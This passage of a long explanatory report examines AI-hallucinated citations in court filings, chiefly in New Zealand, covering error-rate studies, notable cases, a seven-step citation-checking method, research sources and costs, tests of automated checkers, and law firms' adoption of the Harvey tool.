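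Even a low error rate per citation can leave many documents with at least one false citation. If every citation had the same independent 6.57 per cent chance of being false, about half of all documents with ten citations would contain at least one false one (1 − 0.9343¹⁰ ≈ 0.49). At GPT-4o's best rate, the share would be about 12 per cent. Errors probably cluster in documents on difficult points, which would leave more documents with no false citations. However, Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document, which would make a false one more likely at any given error rate.

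The figures give little support to the idea that GPT-5.1's error rate is higher because newer models cite more obscure cases. GPT-4o had the lowest error rate even though it drew on the widest range of cases. The median case it cited had as few as 105 citations, compared with more than 500 for GPT-3.5, which mostly cited landmark cases. This does little to ease the worry about New Zealand law, because a case with 105 citations is not obscure by the standards of a small country.

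The prompts may have made the models look worse than they are in ordinary use, because they came from filings in which AI had already made errors. They may also have made the models look better, because the facts were in good order. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that people without lawyers often leave out important facts, bury them in a long story or rely on popular misconceptions about the law. They cite research in which models silently filled in missing details 41.1 per cent of the time. Lou and Shin think it plausible that lay prompts produce more legal hallucinations, but have not measured this.

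Older, much higher figures still circulate. In a 2024 study that Lou and Shin cite, Dahl and colleagues found hallucination rates from 58 per cent for GPT-4 to 88 per cent for Llama 2. Those models are long out of date. Dahl and colleagues also tested answers to questions about federal court cases rather than citations in drafted documents, so the fall from 58 to 6.57 per cent does not measure progress.

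The Princeton figures are becoming outdated. The test included no documents written by a GPT-6 model or by any version of Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so it leaves out all the strongest chatbots of December 2026. Some of them may do much better, but errors rose between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, so a filer cannot safely assume that a newer model makes fewer errors.

Web search probably matters more than the choice of model. A chatbot that searches can open a page about a case and copy the name and reference from it, which should make invented cases much rarer. It may still misstate what a case decided, as even specialist legal tools with retrieval do. The Princeton rates are for each model as a whole, so they do not show how much search helps.

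Search results can also mislead a person who checks a case too quickly. When the NZ Skeptics writer searched for Fowlie and Stonex, the results were media reports about the hallucination, so anyone who looked only at the number of results might conclude that the case was real. Legal databases have a similar problem because judges name false cases when they criticise them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how the databases represent those cases.

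### Counting the court cases

*AI Hallucination Cases*, kept by Charlotin, is the best-known worldwide list of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It had 1,312 cases in April 2026 and 1,455 in May. By October, when Demir cited it, the total was 2,203, and more than half of them, 1,264, were from 2026. The list has been growing by roughly 150 cases a month, and at that pace it would have reached about 2,400 by early December.

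There seems to be no published total of New Zealand cases. The New Zealand Law Society lists AI cases from other countries on its website, and in September 2026 it still said that New Zealand ones would follow. There are at least five: *Wikeley*, *LMN v STC*, *O'Driscoll*, *Jones* and *Chen*. The real number is almost certainly higher, since nobody is known to have searched the decisions of every court and tribunal.

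Any such list misses most false citations. A false citation is included only if somebody notices it, the judge mentions it in a decision, the decision becomes public and the person keeping the list finds it. Invented cases that a lawyer catches before filing are never listed, nor are those in disputes that settle before anyone looks up the authorities. Judges may also ignore a bad citation because the argument fails anyway. Charlotin's list deliberately leaves out false citations with no link to AI, but it includes a few decisions in which someone alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it.

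The list also can't give an error rate. That would require knowing how many filings were prepared with AI, including those with no mistakes. If the 2,203 cases came from 100,000 such filings, the problem would be serious, but if they came from ten million, the false citations that courts catch would be rare. The growth is just as hard to interpret, since it could mean that more people are using AI, that judges have become more suspicious, or that the tools have got worse.

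Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a count for the United Kingdom. When he wrote about his first case in February 2025, he knew of only two or three and expected better technology to solve the problem. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 entries in October, some of them only suspected. Lee provisionally put 64 per cent in a category for people without lawyers, which also includes lawyers representing themselves, and 18 per cent in one for lawyers and their teams. The rest were mixed or unclear. He warns that these figures do not show which group makes more errors, because people without lawyers may file more AI-drafted documents, or judges may check the cases they cite more often.

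### A false case from a web search

People whose court filings contained hallucinations had most often used chatbots, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), an AFP report in Digital Journal. But a recent English case, *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, suggests that a person can pick up a false citation without opening a chatbot.

In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided to continue prosecuting a boy for a rape he allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written reasons cited a 2024 Court of Appeal case called *R v J* three times. The boy challenged her decision in the High Court, and the CPS disclosed the reasons to his lawyers on 7 October. The lawyers discovered that *R v J* did not exist, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026).

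The prosecutor then said in a witness statement that the citation was an error and that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real 2009 House of Lords decision. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal propositions in her reasons were not in *R v JTB* either. If they were right, her replacement for the invented case was a misattribution.

The High Court gave judgment on 29 October. Rose (2026) reported in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the false case made no difference. The challenge depended on whether the principles in her reasons were wrong in law. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others and dismissed the challenge.

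The judges did not explain where *R v J* had come from, so the link to AI rests on a newspaper's account. Bot Mutiny reports that the Guardian understood the citation to have come from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) says only that an AI search summary may have supplied it.

Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the ordinary links, and a busy person could easily copy a case from it without thinking of it as AI output. New Zealand's GenAI guidelines are mostly about chatbots, so someone who had only searched the web might not realise that the warnings applied to them, and could honestly answer no if a court form asked whether they had used a chatbot.

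## Checking a citation before filing it

Checking a citation means opening the judgment and reading the part the document relies on. Anyone can do this for free for most decisions that New Zealand's senior courts (the High Court, the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court) have given since about 2005. AI tools can help find errors, but even the most thorough tool in a 2026 test missed about one in six errors.

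### Seven steps

The judges in *Jones* and *Chen* told filers to cite genuine authorities correctly, but did not explain how to check them. Britain's Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, now requires legal representatives to confirm that each authority exists, that the citation leads to it and that the authority supports the proposition, according to the New Zealand Law Society's digest of overseas cases. The steps below cover those points, as well as quotations, appeals and foreign law.

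1. List every authority beside the proposition it supports, with a paragraph number. The list exposes cases that support nothing, and dates that can't be right, such as a judgment older than the Act it supposedly interprets. It can't show whether a case exists.
2. Find the judgment in an authoritative source, such as a court's website, an established legal database or a printed law report. Search for the name and the number separately. This catches invented cases, but it can also raise a false alarm about a real judgment that nobody has put online.
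3. Match the name, year, court and number against the first page of the judgment. This catches a real name with another case's reference. It misses a correctly cited case that is about something else.
4. Read the cited paragraph, and enough around it to see whose view it gives. Judges often summarise an argument before rejecting it, and a dissenting judge's opinion is not the court's. This step catches misattributed authorities, but not changes in the law since the judgment.
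5. Compare any quotation with the judgment word for word. This catches invented and altered quotations. An accurate quotation can still mislead if the next sentence qualifies it, so this step does not replace the one before.
6. Check whether a higher court reversed the decision, whether later judges declined to follow it, and whether Parliament has changed the statute. This catches law that is out of date. It is the hardest step to complete with free sources, which may not include every later case.
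7. Confirm that the case is New Zealand law, or say in the document that it is not. The letters in a neutral citation usually settle this: NZHC is New Zealand's High Court and EWHC is the one for England and Wales. This catches foreign law presented as binding, but does not show how much weight a New Zealand judge would give it.

Statutes need the same checks, and they are easier to find. *Tools for Legal Research* (Doughty and Buller, 2025) points readers to the free New Zealand Legislation website, which has official copies of Acts and every version in force or enacted since 2008.

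The fourth step takes the longest and is probably the one busy people skip. In *Pasuengos v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship (No 2)*, an Australian case in the New Zealand Law Society's digest, two solicitors had filed submissions citing three non-existent authorities from an AI-assisted Google search. The court thought the main failure was that nobody had properly assessed what the research produced, which went beyond leaving citations unverified. It relied on an earlier judge's view that lawyers have a duty to confirm both that AI-generated citations are accurate and that the cases are relevant.

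### Where to look, and what it costs

Courts of New Zealand explains where to find judgments from each level of court, and the New Zealand Law Society's *Case Law (New Zealand)* lists free and paid sources for dozens of courts, tribunals and report series. The main ones are these:

| Source | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Courts of New Zealand website | All Supreme Court judgments; Court of Appeal and High Court judgments of public interest, for 90 days | Free |
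| Judicial Decisions Online, run by the Ministry of Justice | All Supreme Court judgments; most from the Court of Appeal since 2003 and the High Court since 2005 | Free |
| New Zealand Legal Information Institute (NZLII) | Supreme Court from 2004, Court of Appeal from 1888, High Court from 1847, and many tribunals, with gaps | Free |
| District Court website | A sample of decisions, with an emphasis on significant ones | Free |
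| Lexis+, Westlaw New Zealand and CCH iKnowConnect | Law reports, unreported judgments and commentary | Subscription |
| Law Society Library | Citation checks, copies and research, for lawyers and some others | From $14 per citation, plus GST |

For a Supreme Court case, the court's website is the best place to start. A case's page may also link to the lower courts' judgments, which helps with the sixth step.

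Judicial Decisions Online is the natural next place to check, but it is not complete. The Ministry of Justice publishes decisions there no earlier than three days after the court gives them, so last week's judgment may be missing. The ministry does not guarantee that the information is complete, and says that the authenticated decision on the court file takes precedence. The starting date for High Court cases is also uncertain, since the Law Society gives 2003 instead of 2005. The ministry has a separate decision finder for tribunals, and warns in *Using the decision finder* that a decision may be absent because the tribunal or court has not made it available through the site.

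NZLII is the best free source for older cases. BusinessDesk's *How NZLII gave NZ a front door to the law* put its size at about 461,267 documents in 206 databases. Doughty and Buller call its collection of judgments "extensive but incomplete". NZLII also offers some free help with checking how a case was treated later. A copy of its page for the Supreme Court's decision in *Brooker v Police* (2007) has links named "Noteup" and "LawCite", which lead to later material that cites the case. The page gives both the neutral citation, [2007] NZSC 30, and the law-report reference, [2007] 3 NZLR 91, so a reader who has one can find the other.

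The paid databases are better for the sixth step. Westlaw New Zealand includes KeyCite, a citator, which tracks whether later cases have affected an earlier one. Its publisher, Thomson Reuters, describes KeyCite as the country's most complete and accurate citator (*Westlaw New Zealand*). Lexis+ has the New Zealand Law Reports, the country's official series.

A person who needs only one official report can buy it from lawreports.nz. The report of *New Zealand Fire Service Commission v Insurance Brokers Association of New Zealand* (2015) costs $30, but its page shows the case name, both citations, the judges and a summary of the issues for free. Those details are enough for the third step, and sometimes they also show that a case is about the wrong subject.

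### The Law Society's checking service

Lawyers can hand part of the work to the Law Society Library. The New Zealand Law Society's *Briefing the library team* asks lawyers to provide the full citation and to say if they suspect that AI generated it and want it authenticated. The Society's *Library charges*, which took effect on 1 July 2026, lists reference checking for "partial/incorrect citations" at $14 each, which is presumably also the rate for suspected AI citations. A copy of a judgment costs $23, or $35 within two hours, and research costs $50 per quarter of an hour. All prices exclude GST.

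Checking ten doubtful citations would therefore cost $140 before tax, and copies of all ten judgments another $230. That is cheap compared with a lawyer's time. The library does not give legal opinions, so a lawyer must still read each case it finds and decide whether the case supports the argument. Research results may also include output from Westlaw's AI research tool, and a lawyer should check citations in that output like any others.

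The New Zealand Law Society's library is open only to lawyers with a current practising certificate, associate members who have added library access, judges, court staff and members of law faculties (*Law Society Library*). Lawyers in small firms can use its subscription databases at courthouses and branch offices, from Kaitaia to Invercargill, but not from their own desks. In the Society's *Law Society library supports the profession of the future*, the National Law Librarian, Camille Tooman, says that her team is seeing more AI-generated cases and that some material still exists only in print.

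### Without a subscription

People who represent themselves can't use the library, and most have no subscription, but they can check any Supreme Court citation on the court's website and most recent Court of Appeal and High Court citations on Judicial Decisions Online. A search on either site would have exposed several of the false citations in *Jones* and *Chen*. Rainey Collins' *Supreme Court threatens criminal charges for misuse of AI* was too pessimistic in concluding that litigants without library access or a subscription "cannot verify the citations AI has produced for them".

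It is harder to check older cases known only by a law-report reference, District Court decisions, and how later courts have treated a case. Litigants can search NZLII by party name, look for a sales listing of the report, or ask the court that decided the case. *Essential Legal Research Skills in Aotearoa New Zealand*, a free guide by Buller, Doughty and colleagues, can help with searching, and its publishers consider it useful for people without lawyers.

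A simpler solution is to cite fewer cases and choose ones that are free to read, since a litigant who can't open a case can't tell whether it helps. Judgments of the Supreme Court and Court of Appeal are usually the most useful to cite anyway, because they bind the lower courts.

### Unreported and suppressed judgments

Lawyers call a judgment "unreported" if no series of law reports has published it. That does not make it secret or suspect, and NZLII's collection consists largely of such judgments. Recent ones have neutral citations, but older ones may have only a court, a registry, a file number and a date. The Supreme Court's *Dorchester Finance Ltd v Deloitte* (2012) refers to the High Court's decision in the same dispute as "HC Auckland CIV-2010-404-6442, 17 December 2010". Checking a reference like that means matching each of those details or asking the registry.

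Most District Court decisions are harder to find, because the court deals with about 200,000 matters a year and publishes only a sample of its decisions. According to the Law Society's list, anyone who needs an unpublished judgment can apply to the relevant registry for access to court documents, which may involve a charge, or recommend that the court publish it.

Suppression can keep a real judgment from being published at all. According to Courts of New Zealand's *Access to court information*, the courts publish all decisions except those under suppression and those about bail. The Ministry of Justice still publishes a restricted decision if a version complies with the restriction, often with the names changed. In *Jones*, both parties' names are pseudonyms, so a search for the man's real name should find nothing.

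A real judgment may not be available to the public. Courts of New Zealand's page for the Supreme Court appeal *Cheyman Lee Mitchell v New Zealand Police* (2023) links to the High Court's decision but marks the Court of Appeal's decision "Not publicly available". The Court of Appeal's judgment exists, because the Supreme Court heard an appeal from it, but a member of the public who searched for it would probably find no copy.

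Suppression is rarely a good explanation for a chatbot's citation that can't be found, because the chatbot probably hasn't read a judgment that the public can't see. If a chatbot's answer is the only evidence for a "suppressed" case, the filer should assume the case is invented.

### Tracing four false citations

In footnotes to the two judgments, the Supreme Court explained what was wrong with several citations. These citations are good for practice because different checking steps expose the errors in them.

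Ms Chen cited "Vélez v Ticketmaster NZ Limited 2023 NZSC 113" as requiring a court to consider a statute's purpose when deciding whether the statute makes contracts unenforceable. That proposition is plausible, and the first step would raise no concern. In the second step, a search for the name finds no such case. (A search for "Ticketmaster" alone is also worthwhile, in case the accent in "Vélez" affects the results.) A search for the number leads to a real judgment, the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Yan v Mainzeal Property and Construction Limited* (2023), which is about the duties of company directors. The third step reveals this mismatch, which a person who checked only that number 113 existed would have missed.

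"Teddy v Police [2015] NZSC 62", from *Jones*, is more deceptive because there is a real Teddy case from the same court and year. Courts of New Zealand's *Elvis Heremia Teddy v New Zealand Poice* (2015), whose title misspells "Police", gives its number as [2015] NZSC 6, so the false reference has one extra digit. A search for "Teddy" finds the real case, so the second step seems to succeed, and only the third reveals the wrong number.

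Even if the extra digit is a typing error, the corrected reference has to go through the fourth step like any other, because the case may not be relevant. Mr Teddy's proposed appeal concerned maritime law and whether police could board New Zealand ships and make arrests outside the country, while Mr Jones wanted a safety hearing in the Family Court. The Supreme Court of New Zealand found that neither the case with the right name nor the case with the cited number was directly relevant. It said the same of "Awatere Huata v Prebble [2002] 3 NZLR 827" and of another mismatched citation, "Baird v R [2013] NZSC 120".

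Ms Chen cited the third example, "Peterson v Forbes 1997 2 NZLR 216 (CA)", on how to interpret the Credit Contracts and Consumer Finance Act 2003, but no judge could have interpreted that Act in 1997. At best, the case could have been about an earlier law. Writing the case beside its proposition, with both dates, is enough to show the mismatch.

The second step is harder here because the citation has no neutral number and Judicial Decisions Online does not go back to 1997. NZLII covers the Court of Appeal in that period but has gaps, so an unsuccessful search would not prove much. Someone with the right volume of the New Zealand Law Reports could check whether the case is there. The Supreme Court found that the closest reported case was *Tui Food Ltd v New Zealand Milk Corp Ltd*, which begins at page 214. It is a High Court decision about passing off (presenting one's goods as somebody else's).

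"Dorchester Finance Ltd v Deloitte [2012] NZCA 226" passes the first three steps because the case is real and its name, year, court and number are correct. Ms Chen cited it on oppressive lending, but it was about an accounting firm's unpaid fee. Deloitte's terms of engagement limited the time for claiming the fee, and the parties disagreed about whether the debt ceased to exist after that time or merely became unenforceable. The Court of Appeal decided this by interpreting the clause. Only someone who read the judgment would have discovered that it did not support Ms Chen's argument.

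*Dorchester* also shows why the sixth step matters, even for someone who cites it correctly. In September 2012, the Supreme Court refused the company leave to appeal. The judges were "minded to agree" with the Court of Appeal's reading of the clause, but reached no final view because they thought the case depended on something else. A lawyer who wrote that the Supreme Court had approved that reading would be overstating the decision.

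A full-text search for "Peterson v Forbes" may now return *Chen*, so the searcher has to open the judgment and read the footnote, where the judges say no such case exists.

### Asking the chatbot to check itself

Suppose Ms Chen had asked a chatbot whether *Vélez v Ticketmaster* was a real case. Without a search tool, the model would have had only the training that produced the citation to go on. It would also have tended to stay consistent with what it had already written, so a "yes" would not have shown that the case existed. A "no" would have been a good reason to look the case up, but chatbots can also wrongly say that a real case doesn't exist.

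According to the New Zealand Law Society's digest, the English High Court held in *Ayinde* that lawyers must still verify AI output against authoritative sources even if they have asked the AI to identify uncertainty or weaknesses. Checking with a different chatbot might catch some errors that the first one missed, but both may have been trained on much the same text and have the same gaps.

A chatbot that searches the web is more useful because it may link to the judgment. The filer needs to open the judgment, because it is the evidence.

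### How well automated checkers do

Liu and colleagues, whose Princeton study also measured how often ChatGPT models invent citations, tested whether AI could find false ones. They built a collection of 1,300 short passages with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contained an error. They took 1,000 passages from briefs filed in American federal appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and planted errors in half of these. The other 300 contained AI-written statements of what a case had decided, which the researchers checked by hand.

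The researchers tested five models on 390 of the passages, first without tools and then as agents. Each agent could take up to 30 steps, such as looking up a citation in the free database CourtListener, searching the web or reading a judgment. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent, running the model Opus 4.8 with similar tools. For each system, they measured the share of errors it found (recall) and the share of its warnings that were correct (precision).

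| System | Errors found, with tools | Warnings correct, with tools | Errors found, no tools | Warnings correct, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 40.8% | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 16.9% | 43.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.0% | 28.9% | 31.5% | 45.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.1% | 21.1% | 30.7% | 14.9% |
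| Qwen3-8B | 41.1% | 12.0% | 35.1% | 14.6% |

Every model found more errors when it could look things up. Without tools, even GPT-5 missed more than four in ten of them, which is further evidence against relying on a chatbot's memory.

GPT-5 was the most thorough system, but most of its warnings were wrong. By a rough calculation from these figures, GPT-5 raised about one false alarm per passage, and Claude Code raised one in every six passages. Half the passages contained no more than two citations, so a lawyer using GPT-5 on a long brief would spend a lot of time looking up cases that were fine. Claude Code would waste much less time but miss more than a third of the errors. For court documents, the more thorough system seems the better choice, because checking a false alarm takes a few minutes, while a missed error may reach a judge.

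Detection rates varied widely by type of error. With tools, GPT-5 found every non-existent case and every mismatch between a name and a reference. It found 95.2 per cent of altered quotations and 83.2 per cent of misrepresented rulings, but only 52.8 per cent of wrong page numbers. Claude Code found about two-thirds of the misrepresented rulings and fewer than 4 per cent of the wrong page numbers.

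The perfect score on non-existent cases is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers made up the names of the law report series cited, while chatbots usually invent more plausible references. The mismatched names are a better guide to a case like *Vélez*, because each error paired the name of one real case with the reference of another.

Many false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. The test included 132 correct citations that could not be found there. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9 per cent of them, GPT-5 25 per cent and Claude Code about 11 per cent. The better systems looked elsewhere before deciding. For example, GPT-5 failed to find an unpublished South Carolina decision in CourtListener, then found another court's judgment that cited it.

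The checkers also found more than ten mistakes that people had made in the original briefs, including "587 U.S. 460" for "567 U.S. 460", an error much like the extra digit in the Teddy citation.

These results are only a rough guide for New Zealand, because all the briefs and the main database were American. A checker that relied on CourtListener would be nearly useless for New Zealand cases, and one that used NZLII could mistake a real case missing from the collection for an invented one, as Gemini did. New Zealand filers may have one advantage, because recent New Zealand judgments have numbered paragraphs, which appear in the free copies. Liu and colleagues blame much of the trouble with page numbers on free copies of American judgments that lack the official page numbers.

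The test did not cover whether a case was still good law, and CourtListener has no information about that. It also used short passages, whereas the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations. Even on the short passages, GPT-5 used up its 30 steps 29.5 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, but no one seems to have published a test of any checker on New Zealand law.

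Lawyers can still use such a tool as a second check after doing the seven steps themselves. Each warning is a reason to open the judgment again. A clean result should not replace any of the steps, because the tool may have missed something.

### When a case cannot be found

An unsuccessful search proves more for some courts and dates than for others. The Supreme Court's website permanently keeps all the court's published judgments, so a Supreme Court case missing from it almost certainly does not exist. A High Court case from 2019 that is missing from both Judicial Decisions Online and NZLII is very doubtful. Failing to find a District Court decision proves little, since most are never put online.

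If a chatbot or an AI search summary is the only source for a case, the filer should drop the case, whatever the court. The filer must also cut the sentence describing what the case decided, because it probably came from the same source. The argument may still work without the case. A party can rely on the words of a statute or argue that a result would be sensible, and a judge will usually prefer that to a doubtful authority.

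Often the proposition is correct and only the case is false. The filer can then look for a real authority, preferably starting from the statute or a textbook. Searching for a real case with a name similar to the false one is a mistake, because that case may not support the proposition either. The boy's lawyers said this of *R v JTB*, which the English prosecutor offered as a replacement for *R v J*. Any replacement has to go through all seven steps.

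If a filer can't get a copy of a judgment but has independent evidence that it exists, such as a textbook or a later decision that discusses it, it makes sense to tell the court. The submissions should say that the filer has not read the judgment and name the source that describes it. For example, someone who wanted to rely on the Court of Appeal's decision in *Mitchell* could cite what the Supreme Court said about it and explain that the original is not public. The judge can then decide whether to obtain the original.

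## Using an AI tool across a law firm: Bell Gully and Harvey

A law firm whose AI tool searches real judgments should get fewer invented cases than one whose lawyers use ordinary chatbots, but somebody still has to open every authority before filing. Bell Gully agreed in 2025 to give such a tool, Harvey, to more than 200 lawyers. In March and April 2026, two much larger firms abroad, Pinsent Masons and Sullivan & Cromwell, sent courts false material written by AI, even though both had policies that required a check.

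### What Bell Gully announced, and who followed

On 23 July 2025 Bell Gully (2025) announced that it had signed an agreement to roll out Harvey across the firm. It described itself as the first large New Zealand law firm to do so, though that depends partly on how "large" is defined. The firm expected the platform to store documents securely for big projects, help with research by searching public and proprietary databases, and assist with complex legal tasks. Its managing partner, Andrew Petersen, committed the firm to high standards of confidentiality, ethics and quality. The announcement did not include a procedure for checking Harvey's output, but firms seldom publish such procedures and Bell Gully may well have one.

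It is unclear how much Bell Gully's lawyers use Harvey. LawFuel wrote in June 2026 as though the rollout were complete, while the firm's announcement said only that it would make the platform available. Bell Gully does not appear to have published any usage figures since. The nearest figures come from Australia, where the law firm Maddocks tried Harvey in 13 practice teams before giving it to everyone. Harvey (2026) reported that 70 per cent of the lawyers in that pilot ran queries daily. This figure comes from the vendor, covers only the pilot, and does not measure accuracy.

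Wynn Williams (2026) announced on 5 March 2026 that it had also adopted Harvey. The announcement came 22 days after *Jones*, but the judgment is unlikely to have been the reason, because the firm had already run a pilot. The firm promised that qualified lawyers would review all outputs. In NZ Lawyer's *Managing partner Ash Hill discusses Wynn Williams’ approach to AI adoption*, Hill said Harvey had built-in guardrails but that the "real key" was a culture of professional responsibility and healthy scepticism.

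### Does Harvey cover New Zealand cases?

Harvey covers New Zealand law, though the public descriptions don't show how completely. Its September 2025 list of sources included New Zealand bills, statutes and court decisions (Harvey, 2025). On 15 April 2026 it added a larger collection from the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, containing New Zealand legislation, case law and some regulatory material, according to Harvey's *Wolters Kluwer New Zealand Knowledge Source* (2026). Harvey gives business law, employment, property, insurance and trusts as examples of the areas covered. Family law, the subject of *Jones*, is not among those examples, and Harvey does not say which courts or years the collection includes.

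Harvey's coverage of New Zealand case law may have gaps. Harvey also has an alliance with LexisNexis, whose New Zealand database holds the New Zealand Law Reports, but the content that LexisNexis (2025) announced for Harvey was American. NZLII, the free collection with High Court judgments back to 1847, does not supply documents to other publishers for AI-related use, so a vendor has to get old judgments elsewhere. Harvey's coverage is therefore probably better for recent commercial cases than for 1970s guardianship decisions, but a firm can check by searching for a few dozen cases that its lawyers already know.

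The lawyer also has to choose the right source, because Harvey could otherwise give a well-written answer about the law of another jurisdiction, such as New South Wales. Harvey's user guide, *New Zealand Wolters Kluwer* (2026), tells users to open the list of sources, select the New Zealand one, type a question and filter the results by legislation, cases or regulatory materials. It advises anyone using several sources to confirm that the New Zealand one is selected when they need New Zealand authority.

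### How retrieval works, and where it goes wrong

The guide does not explain what happens inside Harvey after the lawyer presses enter. Retrieval systems generally work like this:

1. The vendor collects judgments and statutes and splits them into passages of perhaps a few paragraphs each.
2. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages about similar things have similar numbers. Many systems also keep an ordinary keyword index.
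3. When a lawyer asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way, compares it with the stored passages and picks out the closest few.
4. It gives those passages to a language model, together with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
5. The model writes an answer, and the software links its statements to the passages.

As with a chatbot that searches the web, invented cases should become much rarer, but the search can still fail.

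If a lawyer asks whether a contract clause limiting the time for claiming a fee also wipes out the debt, which was the issue in *Dorchester Finance v Deloitte*, the search may return the wrong passages. A paragraph setting out the losing side's argument can closely match the question, and if the software has split the judgment just before the judge rejects that argument, the model won't receive the rejection.

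The model may also misstate a passage that the search correctly found. If a summary presented the Supreme Court's tentative remark about the clause as approval, the citation would still be correct and the link would still work. A lawyer would notice the error only by opening the link and reading the paragraph.

A gap in the collection is harder to see. If the Supreme Court's judgment is missing, the answer won't mention it, and the Court of Appeal's decision will appear to be final. If the collection contains nothing relevant, the tool should report that, but the model may use the closest document it was given or fall back on its training. In a very similar situation in Demir's test, small general-purpose models often picked a holding from the list when the right one was absent.

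### Tests of specialist tools

The hallucination rate that lawyers quote most often dates from 2024. In a study that Demir cites, commercial legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of queries, although some vendors had marketed theirs as hallucination-free. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick flattering or damning results afterwards. They tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, not Harvey, and the products have changed since. The study also counted answers to research questions, so its rates don't show what share of citations were false.

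It remains good evidence that retrieval alone does not solve the problem, and courts have since seen the same failure. According to Demir, an American federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Demir's own 2026 experiment suggests that checking one kind of model against another could make such tools safer. Besides the six text-generating models, he tested four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. When no listed holding was right, the decision models still chose one in 30 to 61 per cent of questions. The most cautious, Jev, also rejected the right holding about a quarter of the time when it was listed. But accepting an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a decision model had chosen the same one, and leaving disagreements for a person to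 review, halved Gemini's wrong citations. A vendor could build in this cross-check quite cheaply. However, half the wrong citations still got through, and Demir tested only multiple-choice questions about American law, not any law firm's product.

Harvey's own statements about New Zealand law are promises without test results. The release note for the Wolters Kluwer collection says that the collection will improve accuracy. Harvey's *150+ New Legal Research Sources* says that answers will come with "precise citations". Neither gives an error rate. A busy reader is also likely to miss the error when a precise citation leads to a case that does not support the point.

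A firm could test a tool itself by giving it 50 research questions that the firm's lawyers have already answered, including ten for which no New Zealand authority exists, and counting how often it cites a case that does not exist, misstates a real one or fails to report that it found nothing. A test of this size can expose a bad tool. Lawyers would still need to check the work of a tool that made no errors, because a true error rate of almost 6 per cent would be compatible with that result at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

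### Did the warning make the purchase look prescient?

LawFuel wrote in a June 2026 headline that the Supreme Court had made Bell Gully's decision "look prescient". The claim has some merit, because lawyers will use AI whether or not their firm supplies it. The two Australian solicitors in *Pasuengos* got their false authorities from an AI-assisted Google search. A lawyer with a tool that contains New Zealand judgments, and training in how to use it, has less reason to ask a public chatbot for a case or to paste a client's documents into one. The firm can also see what its lawyers are doing with AI, which it can't if they use their own phones.

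But the Court's concern was with false citations and unverified output, not with which product to buy. Both people it warned were representing themselves, as Buddle Findlay (2026) also pointed out, and neither could have signed up for a law firm's platform. Harvey's output still needs to be verified, and a firm that gives 200 lawyers a fast way to produce legal text will have more of it to check.

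The dates don't support the claim either. By July 2025 the judiciary's GenAI guidelines were 19 months old, and the Court of Appeal had already dealt with non-existent cases in *Wikeley*. In June 2025 the English judges in *Ayinde* had called on managing partners to take practical measures to ensure their lawyers used AI properly. Harvey already had more than 500 clients in 54 countries. Bell Gully did not need foresight to see that hallucinated citations were a risk or that large firms were buying Harvey. Its announcement did not mention false citations. The Wolters Kluwer collection, probably the feature most relevant to the Court's warning, arrived nine months after the announcement and two months after *Jones*.

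The purchase may still have been a good one. Showing that would require evidence about the firm's filings, such as how many false citations its reviewers catch and miss. No New Zealand firm is known to have published such evidence.

### Sullivan & Cromwell: two checks that failed

On 9 April 2026 the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Boies Schiller Flexner, a firm on the other side, noticed errors in it. Andrew Dietderich, a senior partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, apologised to the judge in a letter on 18 April and wrote that some of the errors were AI hallucinations (*In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al*, 2026).

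In New Zealand, MinterEllisonRuddWatts got a detail of the apology wrong when it reported that the motion contained more than 40 inaccuracies. The schedule attached to the letter has 42 entries across six documents, and only 21 concern the motion. (Some entries correct several errors, so a count of individual errors would be higher.) The firm that apologised did not believe that AI had caused the errors in the other five documents, and it said that people were at least partly responsible for some of those in the motion.

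MinterEllisonRuddWatts also mentioned non-existent legal sources. That seems to come from the letter's general definition of a hallucination, since the schedule identifies no case as non-existent. According to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency Please Don't Sanction Us For All These* (2026), the corrections included wrong page references, wrong volume numbers and quotations that were not in the cases. One real case, *Soundview Elite*, had the wrong volume, page and year. A search for its name would still have found it, just as a search for "Teddy" finds a real New Zealand case.

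Sullivan & Cromwell's rules were stricter than most. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm tracked completion. The training told them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual required them to check every citation independently. The firm admitted that whoever prepared the motion had not followed the AI policy. A separate citation review, which the firm requires even when no one has used AI, then failed to catch the errors. The firm did not name the tool or the people who skipped the check in its letter.

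It also does not describe any record showing that someone had opened each case. The firm could prove that its lawyers had done the training, but apparently not that anyone had followed it.

### Pinsent Masons: three lawyers and one rule

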